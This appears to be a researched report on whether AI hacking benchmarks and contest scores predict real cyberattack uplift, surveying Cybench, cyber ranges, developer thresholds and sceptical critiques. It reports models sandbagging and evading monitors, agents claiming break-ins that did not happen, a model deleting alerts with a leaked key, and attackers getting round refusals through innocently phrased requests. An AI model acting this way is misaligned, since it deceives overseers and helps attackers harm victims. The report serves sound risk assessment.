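# Whether success on hacking contests and benchmarks predicts what AI adds to real cyberattacks

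## What hacking tests measure and what uplift means

Offensive cyber skill is the ability to find weaknesses in computer systems and use them to get in, steal data or do damage. AI developers, government institutes and university researchers now test large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for this skill. They borrow many of their tests from hacking contests and build others from known software flaws or simulated company networks. Developers and governments treat the scores as warnings about real cyberattacks, and developers adjust their safeguards to a model's cyber skill. OpenAI did so when GPT-6 Astra reached the company's "Critical" threshold, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Specialists disagree about whether the scores should be treated as warnings. Much of the disagreement is about what the tests leave out, and some of it arises because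 people use the word "uplift" to mean several things.

### A contest puzzle and a real extortion

A capture-the-flag contest (CTF) is a hacking competition in which each puzzle hides a secret string of characters, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system. Players submit the flag to prove they broke in.

Suppose a contest organiser sets up a small website for an imaginary courier, Harbour Parcels. The player gets the site's address, a copy of its code and a one-line instruction saying that the flag is in the manager's private note. The player reads the code and notices that the tracking page puts whatever a visitor types as a parcel number into a database request without checking it. A parcel number normally brings back one parcel, but the player enters text that makes the database return every record, including the manager's note. The player then submits the flag, and the puzzle counts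 as solved once the scoring program confirms that it matches the stored answer.

An AI agent works through the same puzzle in a loop. The agent is a model plus an agent framework, software that lets the model run commands and keep track of its progress over many steps. In *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), the model proposes a command, the test computer runs it, and the output goes into the agent's memory. This repeats until the agent submits an answer or runs out of turns.

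A gang that wants money from a real courier firm carries out an attack chain, a sequence of steps from picking the target to getting something of value out of it.

| Step | What the gang has to do | Does the puzzle cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a victim | Find a firm that can pay, probably will pay, and has a way in | No: the organiser names the target |
| Getting in | Trick an employee, buy or steal a password, or use a software flaw | Partly: one flaw, on one machine, and the player knows it is there |
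| Staying in | Survive restarts and password changes, gain higher privileges, move to other machines | No |
| Avoiding detection | Get past security software and the staff who watch its alerts | No: nobody is watching, and failed attempts cost nothing |
| Taking data | Work out which files would hurt the firm and copy them out | Barely: the flag is one string, and the instructions say where it is |
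| Getting paid | Negotiate, collect the money, make it spendable, avoid arrest | No |

Security professionals divide the chain in other ways. The Cyber Kill Chain, developed by the arms company Lockheed Martin, has seven phases, from reconnaissance to "actions on objective". The last phase covers everything the intruder came to do, so it groups stealing files with collecting the ransom, although these are quite different jobs for an extortion gang.

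Harbour Parcels is an easy puzzle. Zhang and colleagues point out that some CTF tasks are toys while others accurately simulate professional hacking, though each typically tests a single skill. Nearly all of them give the solver the hint in the second row of the table. *PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "presumption of guilt" because the solver knows from the start that the target machine has a vulnerability. A real attacker without that hint could spend much of the time looking for a vulnerable machine.

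### The kinds of test in use

The simplest tests are multiple-choice questions about security, which involve no hacking. CyberMetric has about 10,000 questions and SecEval more than 2,000, while CTIBench covers threat intelligence, the study of attackers and their methods. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) compared leading models' scores on such questions with their scores in contests where each side defends its own servers while attacking the other's. The models scored about 70% on the questions and between 20% and 40% in the contests. These scores aren't directly comparable, because guessing earns marks on multiple-choice questions but hardly ever in a contest, and the models tested are now old. Still, the results suggest that a model may be able to describe an attack without being able to carry it out.

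Collections of capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles test whether an AI can carry out hacking tasks. AI companies have widely adopted Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles that Zhang and colleagues took from four competitions held between 2022 and 2024. The puzzles cover code-breaking, web security, forensics, exploiting faulty programs and reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. The researchers measured each puzzle's difficulty by the fastest human team's time, which ranged from two minutes to nearly 25 hours. Such collections are deliberately simplified. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviewed 18 test set-ups from the research literature. All of them used separate, fixed challenges with no opposing team, and all but two pointed the agent at a single machine.

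Other cyber benchmarks start from flaws in real software. Each of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks gives the agent a rough description of a known flaw in an open-source program, which the agent has to find and reproduce. Test builders often simplify the program's surroundings. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tests whether agents can exploit old flaws in the Firefox browser, it switches off the browser's sandbox, which normally confines a hijacked web page. *PACEbench*, by Liu and colleagues, instead makes the surroundings harder by mixing vulnerable machines with fully patched ones and placing firewalls in front of some targets. The FrontierCyber suite, from the testing company Irregular, gives the agent a goal on current, off-the-shelf software or hardware, with no known or planted flaw to start from. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the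 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

The test closest to a whole operation is a cyber range, a simulated network in which an agent can try a multi-step attack from start to finish. The ranges that outside testers used on Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, contained outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. The agent had to link several break-ins across different machines to reach a goal such as copying out data. Anthropic adds that these ranges lack many features of real networks, including defensive tools. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 still failed most runs on a 32-step range from the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body. Mythos Preview finished three runs in ten and GPT-5.5 two, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

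Some scenario tests include a little of the friction found in real attacks. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes environments with monitoring tools that react to the intruder and simulated employees who may fall for a deception. Irregular builds each scenario from a real incident and keeps it private, so that the answer cannot be in a model's training data. The company concedes that no simulation fully reproduces the defences and the people of a working organisation.

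### How quickly the puzzles ran out

In August 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on Cybench. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5% of the puzzles without hints. No model solved a puzzle that had taken the fastest human team longer than 11 minutes. Twenty months later, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved all 35 Cybench puzzles it was tested on, in all ten attempts at each.

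The test conditions differed, since Zhang and colleagues allowed one attempt of fifteen turns and Anthropic left out five puzzles for technical reasons. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet never got above 20% even when Zhang and colleagues tried other agent frameworks and three attempts, so most of the rise in scores must come from the models.

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports a steeper rise in scores on the CTF challenges the company uses, from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November.

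Developers have since begun to leave CTF scores out of their reports. Anthropic judged in April 2026 that Cybench was no longer informative about leading models, and the five cyber evaluations it reported for Claude Opus 5 in July did not include it. The UK institute had already moved from chat-based probing to CTFs and then to multi-step simulations, according to its summary in OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The newest published figures are in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which appeared after the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench and 89.6% on a test of rediscovering known flaws, up from 61.7% and 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. Scores on these replacement tests are therefore also moving toward the maximum. CyScenarioBench scores can't be used to rank different developers' models, because each developer's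 score is based on a different set of tasks.

### Three things that can improve

All the figures so far are autonomous scores, meaning the share of tasks that an AI agent completes without human help. These scores depend on how many tries the agent gets. Anthropic's 83% CyberGym figure for Mythos Preview is based on one try per task, whereas Liu and colleagues count a task as solved if any of five tries succeeds. An agent with a 30% chance of success on each independent try would score 30% under the first rule and 83% under the second, since 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83. Unlike in a laboratory, each failed try on a guarded network may set off an alarm.

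An average score can also hide uneven progress across skills. On Irregular's short, single-skill tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in both simulated network attacks and exploitation, up from 94% and 85% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores in evasion, the skill of staying unnoticed, rose only from 51% to 52%.

Human uplift is how much more people achieve with access to AI than similar people achieve without it. In an invented example, 12 of 20 trainees with an AI assistant complete an intrusion exercise, as do 7 of 20 comparable trainees without one, so the uplift is 25 percentage points. It also matters who gets the help, because AI adds to the number of possible attackers only when it enables people who could not have mounted an attack at all. Irregular distinguishes this from speeding up operators who were already capable.

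Operational uplift is the difference AI makes to the number, speed, cost or success of real attacks. Governments and potential victims care about this difference, but no laboratory measures it.

One might expect the three to rise together. They need not.

An autonomous score can go up while most people gain nothing from it. Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but only vetted organisations get Mythos, and Fable has safeguards that intervene on risky cyber tasks. The 76.3% above is Mythos's score, so a criminal with a Fable account does not automatically get that level of help.

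An AI model can help a human hacker even if it scores poorly when working alone, so a low score can understate uplift. When Zhang and colleagues broke their puzzles into intermediate questions, such as which file contained the flaw, OpenAI's o1-preview answered 46.8% of the questions, although it could finish only 10% of the puzzles alone. Those answers might have helped someone stuck halfway, but this is an inference because the study had no human participants.

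Operational uplift can rise while the other two stay the same. A gang might use last year's model to write its ransom demands in ten languages and to sort stolen files by how embarrassing they are. Hacking tests would not detect this change. The reverse can also happen. A gang might break into 20 firms a month but have negotiators for only four. If AI doubles its break-ins to 40, its income stays about the same unless it uses the wider choice to pick richer victims. Negotiation is the bottleneck here, meaning the step whose cost or difficulty limits how many operations succeed.

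### What would show that the scores predict anything

This report is concerned with predictive validity, which is how well a test score forecasts performance on the real task it stands for. Happe and Cito use the term construct validity for a different property, how closely a benchmark approximates the real work. A realistic test can still predict badly if it leaves out the one step that decides the outcome. An artificial test can predict well if it isolates a skill that is scarce, so CTF scores could be predictive even though CTFs look nothing like extortion.

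A direct test would compare models' scores on hacking tests with the outcomes of real attacks. The scores would have to cover a series of models on the same tasks, with agent frameworks and budgets that attackers could plausibly afford. The budget matters because Mythos Preview's results in outside testing kept improving as testers let it process more text. Researchers would also need to know how many real attacks took place, how many succeeded, how long they took and how much they cost the victims. They would have to know which attackers used which model, and for which steps, and compare them with similar attackers who used none. Without that comparison, researchers could attribute a rise in ransomware to AI when it had other causes. If gains in score then regularly came before gains in real attacks, the scores could reasonably be used as a forecast.

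Benchmark makers have not yet shown that scores predict real attacks. Zhang and colleagues consider well-chosen CTFs "effective proxies for real-world hacking", but the outside measure they offer is how long human contest teams took to solve each task, which shows how hard the task is but not whether it resembles an attack. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues call the link between benchmark results and real security work an open challenge. Data on the outcomes of real attacks are hard to get because many victims keep quiet and attackers do not publish their failures. The link also needs to be tested soon, because once every new model scores close to 100%, the scores will vary too little to predict differences in real attacks.

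Without a direct test, opinion is divided into three positions. Sceptics think the scores reveal little about real operations, because solving isolated puzzles on undefended machines is a small part of an attack. Others treat the scores as an early warning, because they expect attackers to soon do in practice what agents can do in tests today. A third group argues that a score is meaningful only within a model of the whole attack, which can show whether a lack of the tested skill was limiting attackers.

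## The case that test scores say little about real attacks

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), both then at the networking company Cisco, make the sceptics' case most fully in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*. They agree that models are getting better at hacking tasks, and they ran a test of their own. But they object that many researchers, including those behind Cybench, present a solved task as direct evidence of risk.

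### From a score to a risk

Standard risk assessment has three parts. Hazard identification means stating what could go wrong, such as a criminal using a model to find flaws in a company's software. Frequency analysis estimates how often this will happen, and consequence analysis estimates how much harm it will do.

A benchmark's builders identify a hazard when they choose a capability to test. The score measures how reliably a model performs the task, but to estimate how often attacks will occur, an analyst also has to know whether attackers want the tool, can afford it and can fit it into the way they work. The score also doesn't measure the consequences of an attack. Lukošiūtė and Swanda conclude that a capability score alone is not enough to estimate the size of the risk.

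They list four factors that affect whether attackers adopt an AI tool and three that affect how much harm follows. Their worked example is phishing, in which attackers send fraudulent messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money.

| Factor | Why it matters | Emails written by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption: cost reduction | Attackers who want money adopt tools that make their operations much cheaper | Favours adoption, since the model automates the writing |
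| Adoption: scaling | Criminals and states both gain from attacking many victims at once | Favours adoption |
| Adoption: accessibility | Inexperienced attackers need tools that take little expertise | Favours adoption |
| Adoption: evading defences | Attackers want tools that get past existing defences at least as often as before | May favour adoption, if fluent text passes spam filters |
| Impact: who the attackers are | Capable attackers with destructive aims do more harm with the same tool | Varied, from opportunists to state-backed groups |
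| Impact: novelty | Existing defences may not stop a new kind of attack | None, since people already write such emails |
| Impact: more attackers | A tool may let people attempt attacks that used to need expertise | Little, since phishing still takes infrastructure and expertise |

A high score means little if attackers can already do the task just as cheaply with ordinary hacking software, so Lukošiūtė and Swanda want researchers to compare each result with what attackers can do without AI.

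The argument shows that a score is an incomplete estimate of risk, but the score can still be informative. Suppose the expected yearly loss from one kind of attack equals the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage per success. The chance of success isn't enough to calculate the loss. But if it rises from 5% to 20% while the number of attempts and the damage per success stay the same, the loss quadruples, whatever those two figures are.

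Sceptics therefore need a further claim. They could argue that attackers gain little from the tested skill because something else limits them, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda offer two precedents for this. They could also argue that the tasks are so unlike real attacks that a higher score is poor evidence of a more useful model.

### Phishing and adversarial examples

Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no surge in phishing in two sets of figures after November 2022, when ChatGPT gave the public a tool that writes fluently. The FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in phishing reports in 2023 over 2022. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit that tracks such attacks, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom's programme for giving away web addresses. The group's counts then stayed roughly level up to the third quarter of 2024,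 the latest quarter the two authors cite.

They infer that writing the emails was probably not the bottleneck. Security researchers reached the same view in Splunk's *Autonomous Adversaries*, after finding that language models had minimal advantages over existing tools for composing phishing emails, even across languages. Their view is hardly independent, since Splunk is part of Cisco and thanks both authors for their help.

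Researchers may also have tested the wrong skill. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite Cormac Herley, who argued in 2012 that scammers write implausible emails on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, a test of how convincing an AI's emails are measures a quality that these scammers don't want.

The phishing counts are weak evidence that AI made no difference. They would miss any increase in how many people each attack fooled, and Lukošiūtė and a co-author concede that attackers may be adopting AI gradually. Lukošiūtė has since given a stronger reason for caution. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reviewed 27 estimates of what cybercrime costs and found the data too incomplete to reveal a modest increase caused by AI, partly because victims leave many crimes unreported. The data therefore can't rule out such an increase. The fall after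 Freenom's closure is better evidence because it was so sharp. It suggests that free web addresses mattered a great deal to phishers, though not that better writing was worthless to them.

The phishing example also shows a weakness in the list of factors. All four adoption factors pointed at least weakly toward adoption, yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda report that observed adoption was low. An analyst using the list in 2022 could easily have made the wrong forecast. The list has no rule for weighing one factor against another and no separate step for finding the bottleneck.

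Their other precedent is the adversarial example, an input with small changes calculated to make an AI system misread it. The paper that launched this research appeared in 2013 and has more than 18,000 citations. Researchers have since demonstrated attacks that could fool self-driving cars or slip malicious software past a detector. Yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda find a "striking absence" of documented cases in which criminals used such inputs to do harm. People who want to defeat a vision system usually do something simple, such as wearing a mask.

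This precedent shows that researchers can spend a decade on an attack that criminals ignore. It applies only partly to hacking agents, because most criminals probably had little to gain from fooling an image classifier, whereas gangs already break into company networks for money. An agent that did this more cheaply would make these break-ins more profitable.

### Models as attackers' assistants

The two authors chose a use of AI that developers had already seen among real attackers: asking a chatbot for help with small technical jobs. Benchmarks such as Cybench test agents working alone, so they don't cover this use.

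Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 requests, each in two forms, based on MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques. One form stated the malicious aim, such as debugging code that smuggles a file past a filter, while the other asked a neutral question about the same job, such as why a piece of code wasn't saving its output. They put the requests to three models, five times each, and graded the answers to the neutral form by searching for expected phrases or running the scripts the models wrote. For comparison, they used 40 blunt requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful prompts.

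| Model | Answered blunt HarmBench requests | Answered when the aim was stated | Answered neutral requests | Answered neutral requests correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 64% | 93% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 13% | 68% | 99% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34% | 81% | 90% | 33% |

The first three columns of figures show that refusals did little to stop an attacker who phrased the question innocently. Lukošiūtė and Swanda doubt that stricter refusals would help, because system administrators ask the same questions for legitimate reasons.

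They then applied their factors to a chatbot that answers questions. It speeds up work and learning a little, but it doesn't cut costs sharply or let one person attack hundreds of firms. It appeals to a wide range of attackers, including state-backed groups, but its users still need technical knowledge, and it speeds up known techniques without adding new ones. The authors judged the risk moderate, and they present this as different from what one would conclude from the scores alone.

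The contrast between the scores and the full assessment is weaker than they suggest. Few readers would expect a disaster after seeing about half the questions answered correctly, so the two roughly agree. They also rated the factors by their own judgement, since they observed no attackers. Their test is incomplete too, because none of its 100 requests covers getting into a network or moving between machines.

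Average accuracy may also understate how much the models help attackers. Splunk compared the results with five years of data on which techniques attackers had used. Every model scored at least 80% on every operating system tested for transferring tools into a compromised system, the eighth most common technique. Results were erratic for deleting event logs, which ranked fifteenth. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 80% on Windows and zero on Linux and macOS. Splunk found the models highly accurate on many of the most common procedures. If attackers mostly ask about common procedures, they would get correct answers more often than the average suggests.

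### What the tasks leave out

Other sceptics focus on the hacking tasks themselves, where the player knows that a flaw exists and can fail without consequences. In *On the Potential of LLMs for Offensive Security*, Missotten, Rimmer and colleagues describe CTF targets as "overtly vulnerable" by design and full of explicit hints. They also think the tests emphasise the wrong part of an attack, citing a 2016 study by the company SmokeScreen, which found that attackers spent about 80% of their time on lateral movement, meaning moving from one machine to others inside a network. The 80% figure is old, but a puzzle on one machine can't test lateral movement, whatever its exact share of attackers' time.

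A failed attack on a real network has effects that a puzzle rarely reproduces. Happe and Cito give the example of EternalBlue, a well-known attack on Windows that often fails and sometimes crashes the target. After a crash, the attacker can't use that machine to reach others. Real networks also have scheduled jobs and careless users whose activity creates openings at particular times, and most test systems have neither. Without them, a test can be harder than a real attack, because the agent has fewer chances to exploit other people's mistakes.

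AI agents perform better when they know the target and the goal. In Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, researchers built ten websites with flaws modelled on real break-ins and tested three 2025 models on them: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models solved nine of the ten when they were pointed at one site at a time. When the researchers instead gave them the whole domain that hosted the sites, with no particular target, the agents found fewer of the flags and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They jumped between sites and often failed to follow up promising leads. Without a flag to confirm success, agents also tended to report break-ins that hadn't happened and to exaggerate minor findings.

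These results support the sceptics' view of the direction of the effect, but not of its size. Even with the broad task, a success cost only $1 to $10 in model fees. That figure leaves out the cost of building the agent and paying a human operator. The researchers also assume that a few repeated attempts would probably not set off an alarm. Sceptics would dispute that assumption, which the experiment could not test because it had no defenders.

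Wiz Research and Irregular also tried an agent on a real incident at one of Wiz's customers. It made about 500 tool calls in an hour without finding how the intruder got in. A human investigator found an exposed management page with a default password in about five minutes. The human had the advantage of having watched the agent fail, and searched with a list of 350,000 possible web paths. The agent started from three directories that a search with a list of about 60,000 had found, and it never looked beyond them. Still, a contest puzzle with one named target would be unlikely to reveal this failure to widen the search.

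Leaked solutions can also inflate scores on public puzzles. Contest players publish their solutions, and developers may train models on them, so a model that appears to work out an answer may be recalling it. Researchers often try to avoid this by choosing flaws disclosed after the model's training data ends. Happe and Cito point out that details of a flaw can circulate before its official disclosure. A test limited to recent flaws also misses the old software that many companies still run. Happe and Cito suggest changing usernames, passwords and file paths each time a test runs. Leakage is unlikely to explain the rise in scores on CyScenarioBench, because its scenarios are private.

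People who build hacking agents have criticized benchmarks more bluntly. Happe and Cito report that Fang and colleagues, who built agents to attack websites, dismiss existing benchmarks as "toy problems" without defining the term. Fang and colleagues made their own tests from published flaws in real software. Happe and Cito reply that Cybench also draws partly on such flaws, so it is comparable to those tests.

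The penetration-testing company Ethiack, which breaks into clients' systems with their permission, criticizes existing tests in *AI Pentesting Benchmarks Are So Bad, We Made a New One*. Ethiack sells security testing and has entered its own agent in the new benchmark, so it gains if customers distrust the old ones. The research paper behind the benchmark, *From Controlled to the Wild*, is milder. It says current tests give "limited guidance" on which agents will do best against real targets, but calls them "valuable for measuring bounded capabilities". The paper's criticism is about ranking products, and an agent that ranks badly among professional tools could still greatly help a criminal who has no such tool.

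### How the case has aged

The phishing figures and the models in the assistant test date from no later than 2024. Attackers have since begun to use agents. According to Anthropic, the highest-risk attackers now build frameworks in which a model carries out one stage of an attack after another with minimal human input. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) goes further and says that attackers moved from experiments to full operational use of AI during 2025. Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and Mandiant sells help with break-ins, so neither can say how common this is. However, a small number of documented cases would be weak evidence that such use is rare, because Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) notes that it remains difficult to prove an attacker used AI.

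Lukošiūtė and Swanda had allowed for such a change. They wrote that the work following a ransomware break-in might be easy to automate, which would save a lot of labour and let each gang attack more victims. They also wrote that they might become more concerned if a freely downloadable model without safety training scored much higher on their test. In their framework, a higher score can therefore raise the estimated risk if attackers can get the model and have a use for it. The cheap successes in the Wiz and Irregular experiment suggest that agents do better on cost than the chatbots of 2024 did. Whether they also do better on accessibility is less clear, because the attackers who worry Anthropic most are those who can build software around the model.

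At GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI governance, Lukošiūtė and colleagues later estimated that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A 20% increase would add $100 billion, which some AI companies have used to define catastrophic harm, but it would be hard to detect with an interval that wide. A yearly survey with a constant bias could still reveal a trend, but the mix of crimes shifts quickly. Six types that made up 30% of individuals' complaints to the FBI in 2019 made up only 14% in 2024.

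As a substitute, they propose choosing attack chains that represent the main kinds of cybercrime and testing models on them periodically. A standing panel of experts would weigh the results alongside other signs, such as AI-written code in malicious software, talk of AI tools on criminal forums and changes in hiring by fraud operations. Swanda reviewed a draft of the report. Another GovAI study, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, begins with a similar complaint, that there are few published models of how AI cyber capabilities might cause harm.

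Lukošiūtė and Swanda also anticipated the main objection to their view, which is that nobody can reliably foresee which capabilities will become dangerous, so broad testing may at least show which threats could arrive first. They grant that their list of factors is probably incomplete, but answer that researchers with limited time still have to choose which threats to study and defend against. That is a reason to spend less effort on tests, but it doesn't settle whether rising scores give defenders useful warning.

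## The case that test scores give early warning

Defenders need time to fix software and rebuild networks, so even an imprecise warning helps them if it comes early enough. People who read test scores as a warning argue that technical skill is hard for many attackers to get, that tests show AI making it easier to get, and that these results come before attackers have the models. Their argument doesn't require the scores to measure how much harm AI will do.

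### Scarce skill and lead time

Irregular argues in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* that a shortage of skilled people used to limit the most sophisticated attacks. For instance, a group needed a specialist in reverse engineering to work out an undocumented network protocol. Models can now do part of this work. On the hard tier of Irregular's private tasks, which require skills such as chaining several flaws, leading models scored near zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. Irregular attributes the rise partly to better agent frameworks, but attackers can build those too.

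Using this skill is also getting cheaper. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an estimate by Irregular that each solution cost about a third as much in model fees with GPT-6 Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimate assumes the same price per token, the unit of text a model processes, for both models.

Many ordinary intrusions take little skill, so the people behind them would gain little if skill became less scarce. The argument is strongest for a gang that has money and targets but nobody who can write an exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to break in.

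Whether the warning comes early enough depends on when attackers can get the model. Developers test models before release, and their safeguards may keep attackers from using a model's full abilities. Open-weight models have no such protection, because anyone can download and run them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a recent open-weight model was four to seven months behind the leading models on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Defenders may therefore have about half a year before criminals can run an equivalent model without restrictions. They have less time if attackers get around the safeguards, as the intruders behind the GTG-1002 campaign did with a leading model in 2025.

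### Why a failed test can be more informative

A model that can't solve a beginner's puzzle on an undefended machine is unlikely to break into a defended company on its own. If it can solve the puzzle, other obstacles may still stop it.

Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 models could carry out a real intrusion, and that 99% of those 200 pass an easy test, as do half of the other 800. Of the 402 models that fail, only two (0.5%) could carry out an intrusion, so failing the test nearly rules it out. Of the 598 that pass, 198 could, so passing raises the probability only from 20% to 33%.

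Sceptics complain about leaked solutions and unrealistically easy targets, but these flaws do little to weaken this argument because they rarely cause a strong model to fail, even though they can help a weak one pass.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied this reasoning to 18 models. The lab set a "yellow line", an early-warning level at which developers should strengthen safeguards, and a "red line" at which they should suspend development or deployment. None of the models crossed the yellow line for cyber offence.

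A low score is less reassuring if a person is working with the model. A model can give useful answers about puzzles it can't finish alone, as OpenAI's o1-preview did on the intermediate questions in Cybench. Tests may also understate what a model can do. OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound because better prompts, longer runs or different software might reveal more ability.

A model could even underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the testing organisation Apollo Research found the model sometimes did this on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry. OpenAI later found that Astra could sandbag undetected when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors. Both findings weaken the assumption that a model which fails a test lacks the skill, though neither shows that a model has hidden its ability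 to hack.

### When every model passes

A test becomes useless for ruling out danger once harmless models pass it too. If 99% of the 800 harmless models in the example passed, 20% of the models that passed would be dangerous, the same share as before the test.

Saturation can also hide large differences between models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* compares GPT-5.5 with the April 2026 version of Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits, but scores on many of the benchmarks first used to compare them were close to the maximum. The gap became clear only on newer tests, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

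Astra has since scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether agents can exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. OpenAI suspects that the model's memory of old flaws inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw OpenAI had supplied, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI built a new version of the benchmark from 20 flaws disclosed after the model's training data ends, and Astra scored 39.0% on it, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

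A harder test leaves room for later models to score higher, but analysts have no record of how earlier models did on the same tasks, so they have to decide again what score should worry them.

### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework links a model's capabilities to the safeguards it needs. The company treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model at the "High" cyber level in February 2026 and placed Astra at "Critical" in September. The "Critical" definition refers to zero-days, flaws that attackers can use before the software's maker releases a fix.

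| | GPT-5.3-Codex: "High" | GPT-6 Astra: "Critical" |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the level | The model removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Without human help, the model exploits zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems; or it devises and carries out new attack strategies against hardened targets, given only a goal |
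| OpenAI's conclusion | It could not rule out that the model had reached the level | It believes that the model meets the level |
| CTF puzzles | No improvement on GPT-5.2-Codex | OpenAI had dropped its CTF set as saturated |
| Other main evidence from OpenAI | 90% on CVE-Bench, a test on flaws in web applications, and 12 of 15 cyber-range scenarios | New exploits for a hardened browser and operating system, as well as newer benchmarks |
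| Irregular's scenario test, CyScenarioBench | Solved no tasks | Solved nine of ten tasks at least once |

To define "High", OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that had done severe harm. It found that each had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. It tested these skills with CTFs, a cyber range and CVE-Bench, respectively, and set a minimum score for each. OpenAI calls excelling on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for "High". Under its policy, OpenAI therefore rules out "High" for a model that fails any one test, but passing all three means only that the level remains possible.

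CTF scores contributed little to the change in February, because GPT-5.3-Codex only matched its predecessor on them. The clearest gain was on the cyber range, where the previous model had completed eight scenarios. OpenAI counted a scenario as complete if one of 16 attempts succeeded, which is a generous rule for a test of real operations. In the scenario about evading monitoring software, GPT-5.3-Codex at first succeeded by finding a key in a log and using it to delete the alerts. OpenAI had left the key there by accident, and the model failed the scenario after OpenAI removed it.

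OpenAI says GPT-5.2-Codex missed the "High" threshold because it wasn't consistent enough. On CVE-Bench, the test of consistency, the older model scored 87% and the newer one 90%. With 34 tasks and three attempts at each, that is a difference of about three attempts in 102. If this result decided which model reached the threshold, chance could easily have played a part.

The evidence for Astra was more direct. OpenAI's experts gave it source code, research tools and a goal, and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra took 29 hours to develop a working attack on a version of a widely used browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test, it found flaws in the core of an operating system and gained full control from an ordinary account within 12 hours.

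Irregular's results are less clear-cut. On FrontierCyber, its test on real products, Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found zero-days in browsers, phones and databases, but it solved none of the seven challenges in the top tier, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's results may differ because the two companies use "hardened" differently, or because OpenAI let Astra run up to 64 subagents at once. But OpenAI's definition requires success against "many" hardened systems and its published account describes two, so the evidence that Astra can defeat many is weaker than the evidence that it can defeat one.

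OpenAI acted before it had concluded that Astra met its "Critical" threshold. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it could not rule this out and paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it announced that the model met the threshold and that advanced cyber access would start with a small group of testers. The release followed two days later, so outsiders had 27 days' notice from the first announcement.

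### Anthropic's decisions without a cyber threshold

Anthropic has no comparable level for hacking. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, covers four kinds of threat but not offensive cyber, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic does have formal thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, called CB-1 and CB-2.

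Cyber capability still affects what Anthropic releases. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* says Anthropic decided against a general release because of the model's large increase in capabilities, and instead gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive work. Rathod (2026), a blogger who summarised the card, describes this as a judgement call that the policy did not require. Relying on judgement avoids tying the decision to a test that may soon saturate, but it makes it harder for outsiders to predict whether Anthropic would restrict another model with similar scores.

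### How quickly the tasks are getting longer

Governments also want to know how fast the danger may be growing. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI estimates this by assigning each task the time a human expert would need, then working out the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

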